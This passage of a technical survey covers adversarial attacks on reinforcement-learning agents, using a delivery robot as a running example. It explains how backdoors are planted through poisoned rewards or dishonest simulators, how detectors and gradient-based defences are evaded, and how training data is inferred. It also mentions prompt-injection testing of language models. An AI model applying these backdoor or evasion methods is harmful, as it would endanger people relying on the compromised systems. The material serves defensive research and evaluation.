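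An attacker who eavesdrops on both rewards and actions can perturb fewer images. For each possible action, one network predicts the next frame and another estimates that frame's value. The attacker applies a softmax to the values and perturbs the image only if the gap between the largest and smallest results exceeds a threshold. With two actions worth 6.2 and 6.0, the gap is 0.10. With actions worth 5 and −20, as at the canal, it is almost 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the attack only there. This timing worked markedly better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as timing based on a surrogate trained in the game.

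The proxies trained for 2.5 million iterations, with 30 passes through each set of 100,000 recorded frames. If an iteration is one batch of 64 frames, they needed about 5.3 million frames, or 18 working days of recording by the delivery robot at ten images a second. The attacker also has to be able to change what the robot sees, which a bystander with a camera can't do. Encrypting and authenticating the wireless link would stop this attack more directly than hiding the simulator.

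### Inferring the environment from the policy

In *How You Act Tells a Lot*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019) first tested an agent that had learned to cross a small grid without hitting obstacles. When they removed the obstacles, the agent still took the same detours. It had memorised the map, so its movements revealed where the obstacles had been.

They then tried to reconstruct such maps. The attacker could query the policy but not read its weights, and knew everything about the environment except its dynamics, including the reward function. Many different maps can produce the same policy, so the attacker also relied on some facts about buildings: all free squares connect, there is one goal, and walls are one square thick. A genetic algorithm, which searches by imitating natural selection, did the rest:

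1. Generate random maps that obey these rules.
2. Train an agent on each map and count the states in which it acts like the victim.
3. Keep the maps with the best counts. Make new ones by splicing pairs of good maps together and flipping a few squares at random.
4. Repeat, and take the map with the highest count.

The test used 20 floor plans of 7 by 7 squares. Each has 2⁴⁹ possible arrangements of walls, about 563 trillion, before the rules exclude any. The search took little more than an hour and got 89.55% of the squares right for DQN victims (about 44 of 49) and 95.83% for victims trained with a policy-gradient method (about 47). Random search got 61% and 69% right, respectively. A map with no walls would be a useful extra comparison, since it would be 80% right if a fifth of the squares were walls.

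The policy-gradient victims probably revealed more because the attacker could compare whole sets of action probabilities, while the DQN victims returned only the chosen action. An owner who withholds the probabilities may therefore hide some of the map. The method also trains a new agent for every candidate map, which takes little compute for a map of 49 squares but is impractical for a simulated city. The attack is a more realistic worry for a cleaning robot that has learned the layout of one private building.

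#### Choosing between known configurations

An attacker who already has a list of possible environments faces an easier problem. Pan and colleagues trained "shadow policies" in each candidate environment, then ran each policy in all the candidates and recorded the mean and variance of its rewards in each one. With six candidates, each policy gets a profile of 12 numbers. They trained a classifier to predict a policy's training environment from its profile, then used it on an unfamiliar policy.

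| Simulated system | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Random guessing | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Torso density, joint friction or motor strength | 6 | 17% | 81.3% |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | The same | 6 | 17% | 82.3% |
| Bipedal Walker | Speed setting of the robot's hull | 9 | 11% | 88.9% |
| TORCS (racing car) | Friction of the road and its surroundings | 5 | 20% | 94.3% |

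The researchers built the classifier from 8 training runs per configuration and measured these accuracies on the other 24. The classifier needed the whole profile because the environment where a policy does best doesn't always identify where it was trained. A car trained on a normal road, for example, drove equally well on rough and very rough ones.

A vandal who learned in this way that the delivery robot had trained only on dry paving could wait for icy conditions, which the policy was not trained to handle. But the vandal would need a simulator for each candidate configuration and a way to run the robot's policy in all of them, and the true configuration would have to be among the candidates.

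Pan and colleagues argue that a policy trained to cope with many environments should leak less about any one of them. They did not test this. If they are right, the owner has a defence that needs no secrecy and also helps the robot handle unfamiliar streets.

### Membership inference

An attacker may also try to find out whether the training data included a particular recording, such as one of a delivery to a particular front door. Researchers call this membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) tested it on agents that learn off-policy, from recordings made by another policy. In this setting the private data exists before training starts, like a delivery company's archive of camera footage.

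Their attacker doesn't know the victim's internal structure or how the private recordings were produced. But it can obtain fresh recordings from the same source and use the same training program to train a shadow policy on them. It then pairs the shadow policy's behaviour with recordings that were used in its training and with others that weren't, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of pair. To test whether a particular recording was used to train the real victim, it gives the classifier that recording paired with the victim's behaviour. The paper calls this attack "black-box", although the attacker has a good deal of access to the training set-up.

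The attacker's classifier correctly judged whether data had been used in training more than 84% of the time for single recordings and more than 97% of the time for collections of them. According to TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning models are prone to membership inference attacks*, the attacked policies were trained with an algorithm called BCQ on three simulated robots, and longer recordings were easier to identify. Shuffling the steps within a recording made the attack less accurate, so the attack depends partly on their order.

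An accuracy of 84% is less alarming if few of the candidate recordings were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 recordings, 100 of which were used in training, and the classifier is right 84% of the time about both those 100 and the rest. It flags 84 of the training recordings and 1,584 others, so only 5% of the recordings it flags were used in training. At 97% accuracy, about a quarter were. The collective attack matters most for a person who appears in many recordings. The researchers told TechTalks that an attacker targeting a chatbot would need to identify a batch of conversations to establish that somebody's data had been used.

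*Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the question to robots controlled by such models. It counts a recording of *T* steps as a member if at least a fraction ρ of its steps were in the training data:

(1/*T*) Σₜ *m*(*z*ₜ) ≥ ρ,

where *m*(*z*ₜ) is 1 if step *t* was in the data and 0 if not. With 200 steps and ρ = 0.9, at least 180 must have been. The threshold matters in practice because a company may cut up its footage and train on only some of it.

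An owner who trains a policy longer to improve it may also reveal more about its training data. Gomrokchi and colleagues found that agents which had collected more reward during training were more vulnerable. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) cites a similar result for language models that learn from automatically checked answers, in which membership in the training data becomes easier to detect as reinforcement learning goes on. A possible explanation, from other work it cites, is that the model's reasoning becomes more uniform on problems that earned it rewards.

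### Planting a backdoor during training

An attacker who can alter the training environment can plant a weakness in the policy instead of having to find one after training. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, were the first to plant backdoors in deep reinforcement-learning agents this way. Their strong attacker trains the agent for the customer and can change the observations, actions and rewards. Their weak attacker tampers with the environment and can change only the observations and rewards, while the customer runs the training and can watch it.

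At regular intervals during training, the attacker added a trigger, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, to the top left corner of an Atari screen. The agent then received a reward of +1 if it took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it took any other. The strong attacker also forced the agent's action, using the chosen one half the time and a different one the other half.

The penalties matter as much as the rewards because the algorithm reinforces an action according to its advantage over the average action in that state. If rewards of +1 and −1 are equally common and later rewards are ignored, the average is 0, so the chosen action has an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If every action earned +1, the average would also be 1, and no action would have an advantage.

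The attacker altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or one in 4,000. A customer who checked 1,000 states at random would have only a 22% chance of finding an altered one. With the patch on screen, the agents took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time. The table gives the average number of states before an agent lost a life in Breakout. In the "random action" version, the attacker rewarded random actions whenever the patch appeared, which required altering more states.

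| Agent | Patch in every state | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from the strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoor from the weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Backdoor with random actions | 20 | 741 |
| Ordinary agent | 723 | 613 |

The ball takes about 20 states to return to the paddle, so an agent with a backdoor typically missed the next ball or the one after. Without the patch, the differences between agents are far smaller than the variation between runs of the same agent, so ordinary performance tests would not reveal the backdoor.

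#### Backdoors without access to the rewards

Many real simulators receive an action and return only the next state, leaving the customer's own code to calculate the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer of such a simulator can plant a backdoor without handling rewards. The attack, called Daze, relies on random actions being worse than sensible ones in almost any useful task.

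The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulator carries out the action the agent would normally have taken, so the agent loses nothing. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. After each of these "dazed" steps, the daze continues with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.8, ignoring the trigger leads to six random actions on average, one immediately and about five more while dazed.

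Suppose the trigger appears beside the canal, and the attacker wants the robot to go forward. If the robot chooses forward, the simulator turns it left instead, for a reward of 5. If the robot chooses left, the simulator moves it left or forward at random, for an average reward of (5 − 20)/2 = −7.5 before any further random steps. The robot therefore learns to go forward whenever the trigger appears, using the customer's own reward function, which the attacker has never seen. On a real towpath, where nothing turns it left, the robot drives into the water.

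A real simulator can't determine what the agent would have done without the trigger, so the practical version of Daze has to work around this. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. They report that Daze performs as well as or better than attacks that, unlike Daze, alter rewards. They were also the first to transfer a backdoor from a simulator to a physical robot. A small wheeled robot crossed an intersection safely in normal conditions but accelerated into another robot when the trigger was present.

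The attacker in this case knows neither the customer's task nor the reward function and never obtains the weights, so keeping them private does not protect the customer. The customer would have to check the simulator, for example by comparing its responses with those of a second simulator from another source.

A vendor could also do damage without a trigger. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) considers an attacker who picks the false dynamics at random. If a vendor always swapped icy and dry pavements, a customer who knew this could swap them back. But if the vendor tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and icy and dry pavements were equally likely to begin with, the simulator contains no information about which one the robot will meet. The customer then guesses wrong half the time. If a wrong guess loses at least 10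 points of return, the expected loss is at least 5 points, whatever learning algorithm the customer uses. This guarantee applies only to learning from the altered training, so the customer could still find out which pavement it is through a trial on a real one.

### Looking for a backdoor without the weights

Secrecy also affects buyers of a policy. A buyer who can run a policy but not inspect it has to consider that it may contain a backdoor, planted by the seller or introduced through the seller's simulator without the seller's knowledge. Many detection methods need more than the policy's behaviour. Kiourti and colleagues tried one that looks for an unusual cluster among the network's internal activations on its training data, but such a buyer has neither the activations nor the data. The method failed even with access to both, because so few of the training examples carried the patch.

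*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) presents a detector for this buyer. It uses the observations and actions but not the weights or value estimates, and it must assess each step as it happens. The buyer first records the policy in a clean environment, one without triggers, which took 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps in the experiments. A recurrent network condenses each step and its history into a list of numbers, *h*. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, then learns to predict the final reward from these lists.

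The detector ignores the predicted reward and uses only the uncertainty, which grows as a step becomes less like the recorded ones. The model measures similarity by

*k*(*h*, *h′*) = exp(−‖*h* − *h′*‖² / 2γ²),

where γ here is a distance scale, not the discount factor. In a simplified version with one noise-free example, the uncertainty is 1 − *k*². A step at a distance of 0.5γ from the example has an uncertainty of 0.22, and a step at 2γ has 0.98. Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps get higher scores on average, but the proof assumes that these steps lie further from the recorded examples, so the experiments have to carry most of the argument.

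The model takes complete episodes as input, but at step 50 the rest of the episode hasn't happened. PolicyGuard therefore attaches endings from earlier recordings, computes the uncertainty for each completed episode, and averages the middle half of the results.

The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The pixel triggers are patches like TrojDRL's in three Atari games, and the behavioural triggers are particular movements by an opponent in four simulated contests.

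| Method | Trained backdoor: pixels | Trained backdoor: behaviour | Hard-coded: pixels | Hard-coded: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SHINE, which needs the complete episode | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| STRIP, which needs action probabilities | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

A seller who withholds the action probabilities prevents the buyer from running STRIP, which did better than PolicyGuard on trained pixel backdoors. The hard-coded backdoors consist of a normal policy, a second policy built to fail, and an instruction to switch to the second when the trigger appears, so no part of the trigger is learned. STRIP and PolicyCleanse couldn't detect them. A buyer who was allowed to read the program might well spot the instruction, so such a crude backdoor is practical mainly because the seller keeps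 the program private.

PolicyGuard's error rates would be a problem for a robot on a street. Against a newer attack, Q-Inception, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal ones. At that rate, a delivery robot that takes 288,000 steps a day would raise nearly 29,000 false alarms a day. Acting only on three alarms within four steps would cut this to about 1,100 if the errors were independent, but errors on consecutive camera images are usually correlated. PolicyGuard also doesn't specify what the robot should do after an alarm, so the buyer needs a safe fallback.

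Guo and Huang also tested attackers who knew about the detector and chose harmful actions that looked normal to it. The backdoor didn't take hold until more than 40% of the training was poisoned, and by then the agent played badly and its triggered steps looked suspicious again. This is encouraging, but the agent had to learn that backdoor, whereas a hard-coded one needs no learning and might avoid the trade-off if such normal-looking actions can still make the agent fail.

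A clean environment may be the hardest requirement to meet, and Guo and Huang list the need for one among the method's limitations. If the seller keeps the simulator private, the buyer has to find or build another. If the buyer gets one from the seller's vendor, and that vendor planted the backdoor, the trigger may appear in the recordings meant to represent normal behaviour.

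## Defences that rely on secrecy and defences that survive disclosure

Guo and Huang tested their backdoor detector against attackers who knew how it worked. An owner can similarly check whether any defence still works when the attacker knows about it and has the policy's weights. A defence that passes this disclosure test protects the delivery robot even after a leak. If a defence fails, it may still be worth having, but the owner should know which secret it depends on and how an attacker could learn it.

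### Defences with a secret inside

The company could secretly blur each camera image slightly, or shift it by a few pixels, before the policy receives it. A thief who copies the weight file without this code will compute gradients for the wrong input, so the resulting sticker may fail. An outsider with query access doesn't have to discover the preprocessing separately, because it works like one more layer of the network. For the linear policy with 100 inputs, a fixed blur or shift produces a different set of 100 effective weights, and 101 queries still reveal them if the replies include the margin. In a robot that a customer can take apart, the preprocessing code is also in the same device as the weights.

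A company can also run several networks and let them vote without revealing which ones it uses. A former engineer may remember which networks the company uses. Without that information, an attacker can still copy the vote as if it came from a single policy, or prepare a perturbation on several surrogates at once.

Some servers look for suspicious series of queries, such as many nearly identical images from one customer. This defence relies on keeping the detection rule secret, but attackers can learn the rule by noticing which queries the server rejects. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) reports that other researchers adapted existing attacks to get past Blacklight, which it describes as the leading defence of this type.

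If the company replaces its policy often, the secret is the current version. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (2014) modelled a similar defence, in which a defender keeps moving a service between computing platforms. Maximising the differences between platforms worked best in short encounters. The most important factor was the time the attacker needed to develop an exploit relative to the time they faced the system. For example, an attacker who needs 20 days to prepare a sticker can use it for 10 days if the company changes the policy every 30 days, but can't finish it in time if the policy changes every 14 days. This assumes that each sticker works on only one version, but perturbations often transfer between separately trained policies.

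### Random choices at run time

The company can choose among its networks at random instead of hiding them. *MTDeep* (2017) proposes this for image classifiers, with a new choice for every image. The attacker may know all the networks and the probability of choosing each one, but not which one will process the next image.

Suppose one sticker fools network A 90% of the time and network B 30% of the time, and another sticker does the reverse. If the company always uses A, the attacker prints the sticker for A and succeeds 90% of the time. If the company chooses between the networks by coin toss, either sticker succeeds 60% of the time. *MTDeep* treats the problem as a game between attacker and defender and uses the game's equilibrium to set the probability of choosing each network. It also warns that switching networks may reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

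The attacker can design one sticker to fool both networks, just as they would design one to work from many angles. If it fools each network 80% of the time, it succeeds 80% of the time whichever network the coin toss selects. Choosing a network at random therefore helps only if the networks have different weaknesses.

How often the company chooses between A and B also matters. Suppose a sticker always fools A, never fools B, and stays in view for ten images. If the company draws once per journey, the attack works on half of all journeys. If it draws again for each image, the chance that A processes all ten is 1 in 1,024, and so is the chance that A processes none. Frequent draws therefore protect well against an attack that needs ten wrong actions in a row, but they make things worse if a single wrong action can put the robot in the canal.

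*Adversarial jamming attacks and defense strategies via adaptive deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested a switching defence on an agent that chooses radio channels while an attacker learns to jam them. Without the defence, the attack reduced the agent's average accuracy to 14%. The defender trained two policies that behaved very differently, with accuracies of 80.5% and 71.5% when nobody was jamming, and the agent switched between them each time its accuracy fell. The attacker had to keep relearning, and the agent's performance stayed almost constant. However, an attacker who knew about the switching could prepare a response to each policy and learn to recognise which one was running.

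A random draw is the closest thing a policy has to the replaceable key in Kerckhoffs's principle. Making a new draw takes very little computation, and with a good random number generator, an attacker can't use the last draw to predict the next. A secret design is harder to replace. A defence that depends only on fresh draws can survive disclosure, since the weights don't contain the next random number.

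### Gradient masking

Some defences pass a test with the real weights only because the test uses an unsuitable attack. In gradient masking, for example, a defence hides the gradient that an attack follows but doesn't remove the weakness. Suppose the linear policy rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before computing its margin. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to an input, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But an attacker who leaves the rounding out of the gradient calculation recovers all 100 signs. Moving every input by 0.1 then lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5, and the robot goes forward.

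Defensive distillation is an older defence that looked stronger than it was. It trains a second network to reproduce the first one's output probabilities, which should smooth the boundaries between decisions. Researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning, but Schott and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable to effective gradient attacks and to attacks that need no gradient.

#### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

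In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning itself makes networks harder to attack. They trained image classifiers as one-step agents that observe an image, choose a label as their action, and earn a reward of 1 if the label is correct. To encourage exploration, the training algorithm picked a random label half the time.

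The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back within the permitted limit whenever a step exceeds it. The tests also used stronger gradient attacks from the AutoAttack suite, and Square Attack, which tries random changes to square regions of the image and needs only queries. The table gives the percentage of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, that a six-layer network still classified correctly. The hardened versions of the network were also trained on perturbed images.

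| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, hardened | Reinforcement learning, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.0 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 48.6 |
| AutoAttack, general gradient attack | 15.4 | 16.7 | 24.9 | 36.3 |
| AutoAttack, targeted gradient attack | 13.6 | 13.7 | 21.8 | 35.4 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Images prepared on the ordinary classifier | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 30.9 |
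| Images prepared on the reinforcement-learning classifier | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

All four versions were right 86% to 91% of the time without an attack. The rows are not directly comparable because the attacks probably used different size limits.

PGD failed on the classifier trained by reinforcement learning, but nearly every other attack worked. The transfer results are the best evidence of gradient masking. The classifier was still 48.8% accurate when PGD used its own weights, but only 8.3% accurate on adversarial images prepared on a different classifier. An attacker who has the weights can still train a surrogate, so having them can't make the attacker weaker. The high accuracy under PGD therefore reflects a poor attack.

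Zou and colleagues also measured the gradients to explain why PGD failed. On the ordinary classifier, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the other classifier, the similarity was low or even negative, about −0.2. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3 and could move the image at most 7 from its starting point. Steps in a constant direction reach that limit after 24 steps. Steps in unrelated directions would typically move the image only 0.3 × √250, or about 4.7, after all 250, and steps that keep reversing would barely move it.

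The researchers accept that reinforcement learning left the vulnerable inputs in place and only made them harder to find with gradients, which the table supports. They also regard this as a practical benefit because many evaluations use PGD by default. But it is also a danger, because an owner who tests only with PGD would approve a classifier that a surrogate attack defeats.

Their explanation for the hardened version is less convincing. They argue that reinforcement learning spoils the attacker's gradients, while training on perturbed images moves the decision boundaries away from the data. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so spoiling them shouldn't hinder it, yet the hardened reinforcement-learning classifier scored 32.4% under that attack, compared with 19.6% for its ordinary counterpart. They suggest that a flatter loss also slows down query attacks, but reinforcement learning without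 hardening gave almost no benefit under Square Attack.

The difference may come from the length of training. Reinforcement learning ran for 2,000 passes through the data and ordinary training for 100. If the hardened versions kept those lengths, the reinforcement-learning version trained on perturbed images 20 times as much as the other. A comparison with equal numbers of passes would test this. Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks designed specifically for their classifiers may find more weaknesses.

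The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked had learned from rewards, and a single gradient step was often enough to halve their scores. Nothing here suggests that learning from rewards makes game-playing or robot policies harder to attack.

### Training on attacked observations

Adversarial training exposes the policy to attacks while it is still learning. The usual mathematical model is the state-adversarial decision process, in which the attacker changes what the agent observes but not the true state. At each step, the agent observes *s* + δ, where δ is the attacker's perturbation, and chooses its action from π(*a* | *s* + δ), but the next state and the reward depend on the true state *s* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*).

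If the attacker can make a change of size at most ε at every step, the policy's value under the worst attack is

*V*_adv(*s*) = min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} Σ_a π(*a* | *s* + δ) Σ_{s′} *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ*V*_adv(*s′*)].

The perturbation δ appears only inside π because it changes what the robot observes, not where the canal is. Suppose the robot beside the canal turns left, for a return of 5, with probability 0.9 and goes forward, for a return of −20, with probability 0.1, so its expected return is 2.5. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.6, the expected return drops to −10. Training to raise *V*_adv therefore concentrates on places like the canal, where a wrong action reduces the return far more than it does on the wide pavement.

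Finding the worst δ at every step takes a lot of computation, so the available methods approximate it. Li and colleagues describe a method that perturbs observations to make the worst action more likely and trains the agent on the results. Another method periodically adds perturbed observations to the stored experience from which a DQN agent learns. Regularisation methods instead penalise the policy if its output changes much between an observation and slightly altered versions of it.

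Adversarial training survives disclosure in principle, because publishing the weights doesn't undo it. In practice, it may protect only against the attacks used in training. The hardened Pong agent in He and colleagues' experiments resisted the fast gradient sign method but lost badly to the temporal attack.

Peng and colleagues found an extreme case when they retrained StarCraft agents against three fixed attackers. The agents' success rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%. Agents that do better under attack than without one have probably learned to rely on the attackers being there.

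PATROL is a defence that uses game theory to balance resistance to attack against normal performance. In a one-against-one battle, the defended agent won 82% of the time under attack. After researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the defended agent won only 38% of the time.

### Defending Go programs

Go should be easier to defend, because the rules strictly limit an attacker's moves, the programs play far better than people, and a person can learn to counter the ring attack on KataGo fairly easily. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this attack in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

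KataGo's developer had introduced one of these defences. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, began from positions that contained the ring. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker.

For another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the victim until it resisted the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker to beat the improved victim. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness.

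All three defences failed against newly trained attackers, which could query the victim's network on any position but didn't use its weights.

| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
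| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring variant | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one of them, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. The attacker then rescues a group that had seemed dead. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and from the December ring variant to KataGo's training, but the May version still lost most of its games against an attack that used a larger ring.

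The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original ring attacker nearly always beat an undefended KataGo, while the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the version with nine rounds of repairs. But the ninth-round attacker used only 26% of the computing power spent on its victim, and the separately trained one used less than 5%.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the victim to resist them. But each repair protected against too few variants. People find the ring variants about equally easy to counter and hardly notice the differences between them, whereas the program had to learn to counter each one almost separately.

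The transformer's failure shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because an opponent that reasons the same way rarely tests the program's blind spots. They suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks or maintaining a varied population of opponents. They also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still practising against it, which would restore some of the uncertainty of a moving defence.

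### Certified bounds

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can reduce the policy's performance below some level. Li and colleagues say certificates are meant to end the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and others break it. The proof has to hold for attackers who have the weights.

CARRL calculates the lowest *Q*-value each action could have if the observation were wrong by up to ε, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. If going forward appears to be worth 6.2 but could be worth as little as 1, while turning left appears to be worth 6.0 and can't be worth less than 5, the robot turns left.

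Policy smoothing instead adds random noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the noisy observations with and without the attack are hard to tell apart, so the policy's results must be similar too. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, state the guarantee for noise with standard deviation σ. Let *p* be the probability that the return reaches some target when there is noise but no attacker. Let τ be the total size of the attacker's changes over the whole episode,

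τ = √(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + …).

Under any such attack, the probability of reaching the target is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Combining the bounds for many targets gives a lower bound on the expected return.

Suppose the robot completes 95% of its deliveries with noise of σ = 0.2. Against an attacker with a total budget of τ = 0.2, it will complete at least Φ(1.645 − 1), or 74%. With a budget of 0.4, the guarantee drops to 36%. The owner has to estimate the completion rate *p* from test runs. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which lowers the first guarantee from 74% to 61%.

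These budgets are very small for camera images. Changing each of an Atari policy's 28,224 inputs by 0.001 is a change of size 0.168 for one observation and 1.68 over 100. At σ = 0.2, the guarantee for all 100 is practically zero. A sticker that changes 5% of the inputs in one observation by 0.5 makes a change of size about 19. More noise would allow a larger budget, but the robot would have to drive with a noisier view of the street.

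*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) measures the trade-off between certified robustness and performance for agents that have to reach their destinations without colliding. The best smoothed policies had an average certified radius of 0.207. Changing an observation by less than its certified radius can't alter the policy's action. But adding noise of σ = 0.10 reduced the success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The paper therefore recommends running the policy without noise, although the guarantee doesn't apply then, and using the certificate only to check how smooth the policy is.

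CAMP tries to reduce this drawback by penalising the network during training when the *Q*-values of its best two actions are too close together, since a small change could then reverse the choice. Wang, Moore and colleagues report certified expected returns up to twice those of earlier methods. The method works only for agents that choose from a fixed set of actions, so it would need changes to work for an agent that controls a steering angle.

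Li and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found that training an agent to avoid risk can also improve its certificate. They replace the average return *X* with

(1/β) ln E[exp(β*X*)],

which is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance when β is close to zero. With β = −0.1, a policy with a mean return of 6 and a variance of 4 scores about 5.8, while one with a mean of 6.2 and a variance of 30 scores about 4.7. The agent therefore learns to prefer the steadier policy. In Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-replacement problem, risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds, especially against larger perturbations. Too much of it lowered them again because the policies became overcautious.

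Smoothing survives disclosure of σ and every weight, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise. An attacker who could predict it could cancel it out or time the attack for when the noise was most harmful.

A certificate also applies only to the kind of attack its proof covers. Peng and colleagues used third parties in the same environment to attack agents trained with CAMP. The agents' success rate fell from 100% to 6% in a StarCraft battle and from 82% to 44% at a simulated intersection. This is consistent with the certificate, because the proof covers only changes to the observation, and a car that blocks the road changes the true state *s*.

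### Why evaluators assume an informed attacker

Companies with private models also test their defences against attackers who know about them. Google keeps the weights of its Gemini models private, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests with attacks designed around the defences in use, "to avoid security through obscurity". (An indirect prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that a language model reads, such as an email.)

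An owner can't measure what attackers know. A test against an uninformed attacker measures the defence and the attacker's ignorance together, and attackers may later learn about the defence from a former engineer or from patterns in the server's replies. Such a test is also easy to pass, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends using it only as a sanity check. The paper adds that an attack designed around a defence should almost always do better than one that ignores it. If the two do equally well, the evaluators probably haven't adapted the attack properly.

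*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a proper test requires evaluators to design the attack after the defence is complete, using everything they know about it. If the owner changes the defence, the evaluators must design a new attack. They should also count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 5 out of ten and another succeeds on images 4 to 8, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80%.

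The choice of attacker can reverse the result of an evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

Testing against an informed attacker overstates the danger from a bystander who knows nothing about the robot's software. An owner can reasonably publish a second figure for less informed attackers and state what must stay secret for that figure to hold. Only the figure for the informed attacker remains valid after a leak.

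### Attacks and defences at each level of access

In the table, "robust training" means adversarial training and certified smoothing. Within the limits already described, it helps at every level of access where the attacker tries to mislead a trained policy.

| What the attacker has | Feasible attacks | Defences that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Perturbations and stickers from exact gradients; private rehearsal; choosing which stored bits to flip | Robust training; fresh random draws among policies with different weaknesses; protection of the robot's memory against changes |
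| Design or public base model, without the weights | Perturbations and stickers prepared on a surrogate | The same, plus a base model unrelated to any public one |
| Queries that return scores or probabilities | Gradient estimates; adversarial policies that predict the victim's moves; copying | Robust training; query limits and monitoring; returning only the action, which slows some attacks much more than others |
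| Queries or matches that return only actions | Slower gradient estimates; adversarial policies; copying | Robust training, including practice against varied opponents; limits on queries and matches; frequent policy changes |
| Training environment only | Training a surrogate; predicting the victim's high-stakes choices; finding situations missing from training | Robust training; more varied training environments |
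| A view of the robot in the street | Obstruction; misleading signs; stickers prepared on public models; cloning from recordings | Robust training; limits on response time with a safe backup policy; private weights, which prevent direct use of the gradients |
| Control of the simulator or part of the training data | Backdoors | Comparison with a second simulator; monitoring for unusual behaviour, if the owner has a clean environment |

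## How weights are protected, in data centres and on devices

The robustness argument assumes that an owner can keep a policy's weights from attackers for as long as the agent is in use. The delivery company has to guard copies of its weight file both on its own servers, which are behind locks and passwords, and inside its robots, which can be stolen.

### Guarding weights in a data centre

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed about 38 ways to steal a model's weights from its developer. They wrote the report for RAND, an American research organisation, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They also sorted attackers into five classes and proposed a security level to match each.

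| Class and matching level | Typical attackers | Scale of the operation | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
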